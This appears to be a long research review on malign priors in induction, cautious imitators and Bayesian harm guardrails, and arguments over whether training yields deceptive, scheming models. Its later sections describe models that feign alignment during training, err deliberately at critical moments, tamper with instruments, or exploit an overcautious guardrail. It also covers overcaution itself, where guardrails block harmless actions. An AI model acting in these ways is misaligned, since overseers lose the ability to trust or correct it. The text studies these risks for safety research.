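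Accidental errors like these differ from sabotage in their timing. A program with the wrong rule fails wherever that rule gives a wrong answer, whether or not the answer matters, so more examples can expose it. Simulated agents would match those examples too and wait for an important decision before giving a wrong answer. In practice the difference is smaller, because important situations are often unusual and the available examples may not cover them.

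When designers know the right rule, they can choose examples that exclude the likely mistakes. Nguyen and Trinh did this when they generated training puzzles from 12,000 rules. Each puzzle had six pairs of grids, and they kept it only if every competing rule failed on at least two pairs. The competitors included up to eight similar rules and every rule that differed from the right one in a single element. Twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying the input, also had to fail. About 71% of the rules they tried produced an acceptable puzzle. Someone using program induction to discover an unknown rule can't apply this test so directly.

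### When a language model supplies the prior

An LLM changes which programs count as short. It gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The description length of a program, as measured by the LLM, is therefore:

Σ −log₂(probability of the token), over all tokens in the program

If the LLM gives each token of a 300-token program a probability of 90%, the program takes 46 bits to encode. If each token were instead an equal choice among 100 primitives, it would take 1,993 bits. The LLM can therefore give a long program in a familiar style a higher probability than a short but strange one.

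PoE-World benefits from LLMs' skill at writing simple deterministic programs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that LLMs were much better at writing these than programs with explicit probabilities. They think this is because ordinary Python is far more common in the training data.

Some simulated worlds also become easy to describe. The Game of Life is a standard programming exercise, so an LLM can easily write its rules. This makes search less of an obstacle than it was in the 20-token example, although the limit on running time still applies. However, an LLM tends to propose the kind of program that a person would write for the task, and few programmers would simulate a universe to solve a puzzle about coloured boxes.

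Agents in another world would also find it harder to identify users whose reference language favours them. An LLM's effective language depends on its weights, and therefore on the text and code that people happened to write. Predicting that language might require a detailed simulation of human history. Choosing a language using weather records, as has been suggested, would make it hard to predict in a similar way.

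Systems differ in how much of their prior lies in the network. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the LLM writes the first set of programs, and a genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines them in a small fixed language without using the LLM again. SOAR, which ARC Prize credits with up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1, retrains its LLM on records of its searches, so its prior changes as it runs.

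If a neural network supplies part of the prior, the prior includes any unwanted tendencies of the network. Suppose an LLM had goals of its own and could recognise which programs would later guide important decisions. It could propose programs that fit all the examples but behave differently when used for those decisions. This would not require a simulated universe, and limiting the programs' running time would not prevent it. The errors described above can be explained without supposing this. Whether training could produce such an LLM depends partly on the simplicity bias of neural networks.

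According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models, code has the advantage that the LLM's role ends once it has written the program. An ordinary computer then runs the program and gets the same result every time. Berman's English instructions lack this advantage because an LLM has to interpret them as well as write them, so a different LLM could carry out the same instructions differently.

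## Acting cautiously on many programs, and reading them

Most program-induction systems in use today solve puzzles or play games. Christiano's argument would matter much more for a system that kept many candidate theories of the real world, gave shorter ones more weight and acted on their predictions. Such a system could at least detect when those predictions conflict. If the intended hypothesis and a malign one made conflicting predictions about an important decision, the system could stop and get a person's input instead of following the hypothesis with more weight.

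### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops this idea for a machine that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. It drops the assumption, made in earlier theory, that the learner's surroundings restart regularly, so that no mistake is permanent.

The imitator starts with a list of programs that might describe how the demonstrator chooses, each weighted, for example, by 2 to the minus its length. Whenever the demonstrator makes a choice, the imitator updates the weights. It then forms a top set of the programs whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of themselves and all heavier programs, where α is a small threshold set by the designers. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any program in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining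 probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an office assistant has to decide whether to send an email now or wait, and α is 5%.

| Program | Weight | Demonstrator would send | Demonstrator would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 9% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Program D is not in the top set because its weight is less than 5% of the total. Among the remaining programs, the lowest probabilities are 30% for sending and 10% for waiting, so the assistant asks with probability 60%. If the demonstrator's answers later rule out C, it asks with probability only 10%. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action without asking than the demonstrator is to take it.

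Let w be the prior weight of the true description. The first theorem we need here is that the truth stays in the top set for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that is 99%. Another theorem limits how much the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then over the imitator's whole lifetime:

expected sum of θ³ ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

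This limit on the sum of the cubes means that questions become rare, but it doesn't cap their total number, so they may never stop. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a made-up travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There were 531,441 possible descriptions of the demonstrator, and α was 10^-14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. If all the descriptions start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50, so it is a very poor guide to how many questions the imitator asks.

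Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the truth stays in the top set. But with the travel agency's numbers, the theorem's limit is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The theorems are better read as a proof that safe imitation is possible in principle than as a guarantee for a real machine.

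*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar rule for agents that learn from rewards. Developers often keep such an agent close to a model of trusted behaviour. The paper argues that this is unreliable when the model is a Bayesian predictor, and proposes the stricter principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

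Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same kind of top set to harm. An AI agent proposes an action, and a separate guardrail rejects it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. They compare the guardrail's many theories of the world to a committee in which one unknown member is correct. If the committee votes, it could outvote the correct member when that member foresees a disaster. If it always uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

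A guardrail that considered every theory would block everything, because some theory always predicts disaster, so it considers only the top set. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the top set

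This works because a true theory rarely loses much weight. The chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data drawn independently from one fixed source. This bound doesn't cover Christiano's agents, because that setting excludes theories that change their predictions at a chosen date.

The paper tests the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a single payout is too high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With α close to 0, explosions were rare, but the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. The paper lists this overcaution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that harmless actions are harmful.

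Simulated agents could exploit this through a malign theory that makes safe actions look dangerous, although it can't make a dangerous action look safe while the true theory is in the top set. If the malign theory makes every safe action except one look dangerous, the agents control which action is taken.

The paper also discusses two theories that resemble an intended and a malign hypothesis. One predicts whether harm occurs, and the other predicts whether the instruments record it. As long as the instruments work, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't distinguish them. A low enough α keeps both in the top set. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering with the instruments as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

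### A malign hypothesis with a 40-bit lead

Both designs assume that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the designers have set α low enough to include it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call these assumptions the main weaknesses of their results and can't offer general guidance on estimating the true hypothesis's weight.

Suppose a malign hypothesis has 2^40 times the weight of the intended one, which is enough for it to make one decisive error without violating Solomonoff's error bound. The intended hypothesis is then in the top set only if α is below about 2^(−40). A threshold of one in a billion is about 1,000 times too high. With that threshold, the top set may contain no hypothesis that contradicts the malign one, in which case the imitator would follow it without asking anyone.

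To keep the intended hypothesis in the top set with 99% probability, α must be about 2^(−47). With two possible actions, the limit on the sum of cubes is then about 10^56. The imitator could ask at every step for far longer than the age of the universe without exceeding that limit. If the two hypotheses had equal weight, the limit would be about 2 billion. Each extra bit of lead multiplies the limit by about 16.

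These are upper limits, and the travel agency shows that the real number of questions can be far lower. But in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post in which Cohen announced the imitation result, Christiano described a case in which the imitator has to ask about every decision. There are N equally weighted hypotheses, of which one is correct, and N decisions. On one of the decisions, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct one dissents. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis dissents. The imitator has to ask every time because the split is always one hypothesis against all the rest.

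Cohen found this situation preposterous as a picture of the real world. He expected most wrong hypotheses to fail quickly, and at least half of those that start with more weight than the truth to get a single paragraph of text wrong. So the number of questions would at first grow only with the number of bits by which the truth trails. Christiano replied that competent malign hypotheses would survive this phase, and that their weight relative to the truth would then determine the number of questions.

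Kosoy sketched a better method for hypotheses that predict a definite 0 or 1. Let ε be the most weight that malign hypotheses could have in total, and δ the least weight that the true hypothesis could have. If the hypotheses that predict 0 outweigh the rest by more than ε, the predictor outputs 0, because removing the malign ones couldn't change the result, and likewise for 1. The predictor also answers when all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks a person. Early on, each question eliminates about half the remaining weight. Later, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, so at most about ε/δ questions remain.

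With a 40-bit lead, ε/δ is about a trillion, and answering that many questions at one a second would take 35,000 years. Christiano accepted the analysis for predictors of this kind, but thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2^100 or more. He also noted that efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough hypotheses to detect disagreement could multiply the computation by the same ratio.

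Later in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen pointed out that eliminating a single malign hypothesis takes only one question, however much more prior weight it has than the truth. Christiano answered that if a malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there are about 2^100 others that are also shorter, since one can add bits to it. If the added bits are junk, all the versions make the same error and one question eliminates them, but the bits could also specify 2^100 different moments at which to err, and then each version would need its own question.

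Cohen doubted that the malign hypotheses would spread out their errors in this way. Using up the imitator's questions would help them as a group, but each would prefer to err at the most important moment. Christiano thought competition would spread the errors out anyway, because it is a bad idea to err when the imitator is almost certain to ask. With two billion competent malign hypotheses and only a billion questions, at least one of the two billion best opportunities has an even chance of going unchecked.

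They also disagreed about whether malign hypotheses get more prior weight than honest ones. Cohen raised a version of the objection that a malign program must be longer than an honest one, since it has to compute the truth before departing from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than another program it runs, because it can generate the longer one first. For example, a short program for a universe might generate a civilisation that writes an elaborate model of our world.

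### Kosoy's two stages

In a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy divided the problem into two stages. Designers first have to make the correct hypothesis's weight comparable to the weights of the malign ones. The system then has to behave well while both kinds of hypothesis have noticeable weight. The imitator and the guardrail deal only with the second stage.

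For the first stage, besides the short pointer to the agent's own source code, she suggested perhaps supplying models of physics or bridge rules without counting their length against a hypothesis. Her later proposal splits each hypothesis into physics, which the universal prior weights, and bridge rules, which turn physics into observations. The bridge rules come from a randomly chosen finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory, so they can be long but must be easy to run. A beacon would then lose its advantage over a camera, because even complicated rules for reading a camera would be allowed.

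Christiano had tried something similar. He worried that a giant universe could carry out every useful computation, and that the free bits in the bridge rules could then pick out whichever computation fits the data. Kosoy answered that a random automaton would be very unlikely to do this. He was also wary of any attempt to write down the right prior, because agents could exploit any remaining flaws, such as a missing anthropic update.

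In Taylor's proposal for the second stage, an agent learns its goals by watching a human teacher. A malign hypothesis can't disagree with the correct one all the time, because each observed disagreement counts against it. The agent would therefore give little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree about the teacher, and learn what the teacher is trying to achieve at other times. Taylor compared this to "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner declines to label cases it is unsure about. She thought the approach was decent if the agent only needs to learn intermediate goals.

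Kosoy uses "confidence thresholds" to mean methods that act only when the plausible hypotheses agree. When a commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggested that an AI could halt whenever its motives conflict, she objected that an AI that pauses at every tiny conflict will always be paused. If the designers let it tolerate some conflict, the malign hypotheses win, because a Cartesian reasoner gives them astronomically more weight. She does recommend confidence thresholds once the first stage has succeeded.

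According to a reply to Kosoy, thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses are about 30 bits ahead and hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability. On the rough figures used earlier, the agents were only 4 to 14 bits ahead, so Kosoy's method would need at most about 16,000 questions, which a few people could answer. But if the agents also save most of the 80 bits needed to pick out the Earth, thresholds won't help. Kosoy thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism could remove this advantage because it doesn't use bridge rules. According to the reply, that probably isn't enough, since the agents would still gain from concentrating on important decisions.

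Asking also has to be safe. Kosoy assumed this in her sketch but said people should question it. Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at once.

### The Scientist AI programme

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the most prominent effort to build a predictor of this kind. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes weighting theories of the world by description length, as Solomonoff induction does, and updating the weights on data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design in which a model generates theories to explain data and a machine uses them to answer questions.

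*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing only the intelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for a predictor trained to approximate Bayesian reasoning. It learns from statements labelled with their context, so that it can distinguish what somebody claimed from what is true. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which warns that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the same mathematics could later be used to build an agent from the predictor.

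This work mainly concerns goals that the predictor itself might acquire. Christiano's agents are part of the hypotheses, so a predictor with no goals could still pass on their message, as Matolcsi's honest oracle did. The better it approximates Bayesian reasoning from a malign prior, the more faithfully it would pass the message on. The choice of hypotheses may protect against this somewhat. Bengio wants the list of hypotheses to include at least the best theory that people could assemble from ideas they have already expressed. A list built mainly from such ideas would probably not contain a particular Game of Life world, but it could easily contain the idea that we live in a simulation.

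In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This alone doesn't answer Christiano, because every particular program, including the intended one, has a tiny share of the space under the universal prior. Christiano's argument depends on which of the programs that fit the data has the larger share.

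### Reading the source text

If a system's theories are programs, people could also read them before relying on them. By Xu's figures, the agents' program is about 16 bytes of Game of Life code. A programmer could understand all of it in a few minutes without finding any reference to a civilisation, a camera or a plan. The code determines everything that happens in that world, but finding out what happens may require running it.

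The reader would still have a clue, because running the Game of Life for 10^60 steps is an odd way to predict a camera's recording. But the intended hypothesis also simulates a universe from simple laws, so the reader would have to recognise which laws are ours. In Dai's comparison, both worlds have the same laws, so recognising ours wouldn't help.

Software can't completely take over the job of reading programs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general test for any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

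No algorithm can perfectly detect malign programs, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then behaves exactly like a known malign program. The new program is malign if P eventually stops; otherwise it never outputs anything and is harmless. Checking the new program with the detector would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can determine for every program.

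The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program. It allows a test that clears some programs, rejects others and leaves the rest undecided, and a cautious user could reject the undecided ones too. The theorem also doesn't apply to programs that must stop within a fixed time, because one can run them on every possible input, although this may take far too long.

### Checks that need no understanding

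Some checks don't require predicting what a program will do. A computer can count a program's steps and stop it before a civilisation would have time to evolve, whatever its text looks like. A memory limit works in a similar way, because simulating a world with agents in it takes memory.

A checker can also scan the text for loops without bounds. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and no recursion, every program in it eventually stops. But a program can still run for a very long time if the bounds are large. Three nested loops, each with a million repetitions, take 10^18 steps in total, and one loop of 10^100 repetitions is just as easy to write.

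Calls to other models need the most attention. If ten lines of Python send a question to a language model and return its answer, reading those lines reveals almost nothing about the answer. Reading a command that runs data as code, like the one in Xu's tenfold Python, reveals just as little about what it will do. A checker can forbid both and flag any large block of unexplained numbers, which might be the weights of a neural network.

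Together, these checks could exclude simulated civilisations and any exact simulation of our own universe from a system's theories. They wouldn't catch a program with the wrong rule, or a compact goal-directed reasoner that fits within the limits, so people would still need to read the programs that pass.

Neural networks are hard to read for a different reason. What a network has learned is stored in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and the code that runs it looks the same whatever those numbers are. Researchers can calculate exactly what a network will output for a given input and still be unable to state the rule it follows. A typical network performs a fixed number of operations each time it runs, so nobody has to check it for endless loops, although a language model can run many times in a row as it writes.

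## Networks trained by gradient descent

Training starts from random values for a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and gradient descent then changes them to reduce the network's errors on the training examples. Many different functions usually fit those examples equally well, but training finds some of them far more often than others. In this sense a network has a prior, even though nobody gives it a list of hypotheses or decides how much weight each should have. Christiano's argument would apply to the network if that prior favoured functions with agents in them.

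### Many settings, one function

A very small network shows where the prior comes from. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if ax + by + c is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If the parameters a, b and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. Each of the other eleven gives a different function, such as "x and y", and no setting gives the remaining three functions. A random setting therefore has a 59% chance of giving a constant output, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions are constant.

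So many settings produce constant functions because some parameters stop affecting the output. When c is −1, the network outputs 0 for every input under eight of the nine choices for a and b. Induction with a cut-off favours short programs for the same reason.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and two colleagues argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that large networks have the same bias. They expected this bias wherever there are many more parameter settings than functions and the rule that turns parameters into functions is simple and nonlinear. The rule must also not behave like a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short seed into output with no visible pattern. They considered this last condition the least understood.

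### Measuring the prior

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias and then changed it to see the effect. They used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are about 3 × 10^38 functions. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network and recorded which functions came out. They approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which estimates how far a string can be compressed by looking for repeated patterns. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is this estimate, much as a program's weight falls with its length in the universal prior.

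The exact rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. A prior of 2^(−K) therefore gives each level of complexity about the same total probability. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about 1,000 times as probable as the simplest ones, and the network would tend to learn needlessly complicated functions.

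Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in one type of network by starting from more widely spread random parameters. Even the weakened version gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. They trained both versions from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and one picked at random would do no better than guessing on the test half. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly on very complex targets. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, although those networks were too large for the full calculation.

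These probabilities come from random parameter settings, but people usually train networks by gradient descent. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), also by Mingard and colleagues, compared ordinary training with drawing parameters at random until a setting fit the examples. For many data sets and network designs, both methods found each function with the same probability, to a first approximation.

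The 2025 paper used this to predict the results of training. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it fits all m randomly chosen examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying this chance by the prior reproduced the main features of what the trained networks learned. Mingard and colleagues still think that the training method adds further biases, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress of large language models.

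Christiano's argument depends on which functions count as simple. The Lempel-Ziv measure detects repetition. A short program that runs the Game of Life for a very long time and prints the state of one cell might produce a string with no obvious repetition, which would be complex by this measure. The same string is simple under the universal prior because its program is short. The experiments therefore show that networks favour functions with visible patterns, but they give no evidence that networks favour short programs that run for a long time. The condition about pseudorandom output suggests that networks don't favour such programs.

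### From parameter volume to program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tried to connect this picture with Solomonoff's theory mathematically. An earlier dialogue, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, had presented the idea with what he called "a lot of hand waving". The later post proves an error bound for a learner that starts with a uniform prior over parameters and updates it exactly by Bayes' rule. For any setting w of the parameters and any tolerance ε:

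total error after N examples ≤ C + Nε + (total error of the network with setting w)

Errors are measured in bits. C is the number of bits needed to pick out w's function in the space of parameters. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of all parameter settings whose predictions stay within ε of w's on every possible input. If the share is 2^(−1000), C is 1,000 bits. If ε is 0.001, a million examples add another 1,000 bits, so the learner's total error is at most 2,000 bits more than w's. A function that occupies more of the space adds fewer bits to the bound, just as a shorter program does in Solomonoff's bound.

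The bound holds even if later data differ from the training data, for instance if a network learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs and then sees indoor ones. But like Solomonoff's bound, it limits only the total error.

Bushnaq then asked whether replacing programs with networks matters more than changing the reference language. One direction seems easy, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The other direction requires networks to learn any short program using about as many bits as the program itself, and he thinks this fails for many designs. He hoped to prove that it holds for transformers, the design behind current language models, when they reason step by step in text. But parameters the program doesn't need can still interfere with the computation, and in his attempts the number of bits needed was repeatedly some multiple of the program's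 length. A multiple of two would turn a 1,000-bit program into a 2,000-bit one, a far larger increase than the fixed length of an interpreter.

A commenter on Bushnaq's earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, questioned whether the connection to program length exists. In the standard theory, when parameters vary continuously, the learner's total error grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, at a rate that depends on the task. The prior affects only a constant term, which matters less as the data accumulates. The commenter therefore saw no automatic reason for Kolmogorov complexity to determine what a network learns. Bushnaq's bound doesn't settle this, since he leaves open how C behaves in real networks.

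### When every step needs its own parameters

Christiano's agents need an immense amount of computation, and in many networks more computation requires more parameters. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives Taylor's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same parameters in several places. Without it, each step of a calculation has its own parameters, and training has to set all of them correctly. A simulation that takes 10^120 steps would need at least 10^120 parameters. This requirement is close to the severe penalty on computation in Christiano's question about the smallest circuit.

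Many real networks do share parameters. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same small set of parameters at every position in a grid. The Game of Life also applies one rule everywhere, so such a network can easily compute it. Taylor notes that a sufficiently large convolutional network therefore has the same problem as Solomonoff induction, but the network would have to be extremely large. An ordinary convolutional network does a fixed amount of work and has separate parameters in each layer. If each layer computes one generation, 100 layers compute only 100 generations, far too few for life to evolve.

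A language model can run for longer because it runs once for every token it writes and can read what it has already written. A model with 100 layers that reasons for 56,000 tokens, as one of the puzzle-solving systems did, performs up to 5.6 million layers of computation in sequence. But the intermediate results have to pass through the text. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, it carries at most 17 bits, so the whole text holds less than a million bits. Writing out every cell of a Game of Life pattern after 900 generations could take more than three million bits. However, a reasoner with goals of its own would need far less space than a simulated civilisation, and writing out its reasoning would give it more time to plan.

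The universal prior weighs finished programs, whereas gradient descent starts with one random network and improves it in small steps. Gradient descent can therefore fail to find even a short program if no partial version of that program is useful. *Proof idea* mentions the parity problem, in which the task is to determine whether a hidden selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule is short, but a guess that gets even one bit of the selection wrong predicts no better than chance, so the errors don't show how to improve the guess. A simulated world would presumably be much harder to find. Having half of another universe's physics doesn't help a network predict what a camera will record, so there is no obvious series of small improvements that leads to the whole simulation.

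### Agents with better priors

Christiano nevertheless thinks that networks can have a related problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the argument he gave in *Better priors as a safety problem*. Fitting a network to data uses what he calls the "wrong" prior, because the functions that are easy for a network to learn don't match what people believe about the world. A learned reasoner inside the network could make up for this by thinking about what is likely, as simulated agents do when they make the anthropic update. The simplest good reasoner might have a goal. Many very simple goals would lead it to predict accurately, as long as accurate predictions helped it achieve them. It could then stop predicting accurately once nobody could check its predictions or correct it.

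His other concern doesn't require a hidden goal. Suppose people train a model to answer questions, including some whose answers they can't check. The model could learn to answer truthfully, or to give whatever answer looks best to the people training it. Both policies do equally well on everything people can check. The second might be simpler, because it only involves things people can verify, whereas the truth about the other questions may be much more complicated.

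Christiano proposed fixing the problem by giving the system a prior closer to a human one. People, with help from machines, would look for the background material that best explains the existing data, such as a set of assumptions, models and estimates. They would use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network trained to imitate their answers would handle the rest. The network would then only fill in gaps between human answers, and wouldn't have to generalize to unfamiliar cases on its own.

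The background material is the weak point. A few pages of notes are easy to use but probably couldn't compete with a network trained directly on the data. To match that network, the material might have to contain everything the network has learned, perhaps as the network's own parameters, and then people couldn't read it. Another researcher who worked on the idea said in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, as quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*. Christiano was unsure how serious the two problems would be in practice.

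### Two routes to a deceptive model

Hubinger made a more detailed case that training favours models with simple goals in a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumed that training is thorough enough that, to do well, a model must understand exactly what its trainers want. Such a model could have the trainers' goal built in, contain a pointer to its own knowledge of what they want, or be deceptive, with some unrelated long-term goal. All three behave the same way during training, so the biases of the training process determine which one results.

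He considered two accounts of those biases. In the first, training has low path dependence, meaning that repeated runs on the same data produce essentially the same function. Mingard's comparison of training with random sampling supports this account. So does grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic makes errors for a long time and then settles on an exact method.

On this view, the outcome of training depends on general features such as simplicity and speed. A model with the trainers' goal built in must store a full description of that goal, which may be very long. A deceptive model, like Shavit's slow deceiver, stores only a very simple goal, so it needs fewer bits but more computation.

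Hubinger thinks simplicity matters more than speed in practice. He cites as evidence an experiment on translation models of different sizes. The smallest models that fit the training data perfectly did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. Picking the smallest model that fits is one way to favour fast programs, so a strong preference for speed seems to make predictions worse.

When training is highly path dependent, the order in which a model learns things can determine the result. Hubinger cites experiments in which researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, several times on the same data. Some of the resulting models handled new tasks in the same way, while others handled them completely differently.

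Hubinger's example of learning in stages is CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to go right. He expects a more capable model to begin with rough rules like this while it learns about the world, including that it is in training. Eventually it knows more about what the trainers want than its rules can express, and training can improve its performance by connecting that knowledge to its actions.

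Building in the right goal would take a long series of corrections, each improving performance less than the last. A pointer to that goal would also need many corrections. Hubinger compares a model with such a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Turning "go right" into a lasting goal is a much smaller change, and he argues that it improves performance immediately, because a model with a long-term goal has a reason to use everything it has learned about its trainers. After that, changing the goal would do little to improve performance.

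Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but his best guess was that training tends to produce deceptive models either way. He made an exception for language models that have only learned to predict text, because their objective is so simple that training can probably build it in directly.

The size of the gap in bits is less clear. He said a gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, whereas 10,000 bits could require a new way of training. The assumption that every model understands the trainers' goal may make the gap small. Suppose a model's knowledge of the world includes a million concepts that could serve as goals, and only one of them is what the trainers want. Pointing to that concept takes 20 bits. If half of the million would work for a deceptive model, pointing to one of those takes 1 bit, so the gap is 19 bits. The gap would be much larger if no single concept captured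 what the trainers want.

### Carlsmith's conditions for scheming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these arguments at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period for which training rewards it, and conclude that doing well now will help it or other AIs gain power. Carlsmith expects advanced models that act in the real world to understand their situation by default, but thinks the other conditions are less certain.

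Training penalises a long-term goal whenever that goal leads a model to give up reward now. Gradient descent also has to turn an ordinary model into a schemer through tiny changes that each improve its performance. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection to any story in which training creates a long-term goal because scheming performs well. But he can't rule such stories out, and notes that people have wrongly doubted that eyes could evolve in small steps.

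A schemer's goals might not survive either. Training keeps adjusting the model after it starts scheming, and if its goals are a tangle of habits and impulses, those adjustments could change them. The model would then have less reason to cooperate with training. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are trained by ordinary methods, are capable of scheming, and stand to gain power by it. He admitted to "just pulling a number from my gut".

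### What a counting argument should count

One of Carlsmith's arguments is that many goals would lead a model to scheme, but only a few would make it do well without scheming. If nothing else favours the honest models, we should expect a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general.

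Belrose and Pope give the example of adding two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that agree with 992 training examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions are wrong about nearly every other pair. Networks do generalise, even though this count suggests that a network trained on 992 examples should fail on new ones. The training process could also reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers searched for networks that fit the training data but failed on new data, and found many of them close to the networks that ordinary training produces. Ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on the new data.

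Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to prefer one. The result then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They also doubt that a network has a separate place where training could insert any goal, since it is usually easier to learn the behaviour that a task needs. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. They put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

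Hubinger and others replied that the essay counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Simple functions correspond to far more settings, so counting settings leads us to expect networks to generalise, as they do. In the network with 27 settings, for example, a constant output looks unlikely if we count functions but likely if we count settings. On this view, a proper counting argument compares how much of the parameter space belongs to schemers and to honest models, which is the same as asking which kind is simpler.

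Another reply is that a preference for simplicity could favour leaving the goal to chance. An instruction to be helpful has to define helpfulness, which makes it longer than an instruction to pursue whatever goal the next random bits specify. Most goals chosen this way would be unwanted.

A sceptical commenter pointed out that moving the coin in about 2% of CoinRun's training levels was enough to teach the agent to collect it, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Another commenter replied that the CoinRun agent couldn't scheme. A model that can plan to deceive its trainers will do well on levels with a moved coin whatever its long-term goal is, so adding such levels doesn't rule out any of those goals. The second commenter agreed that the extra computation scheming requires counts against schemers to some degree.

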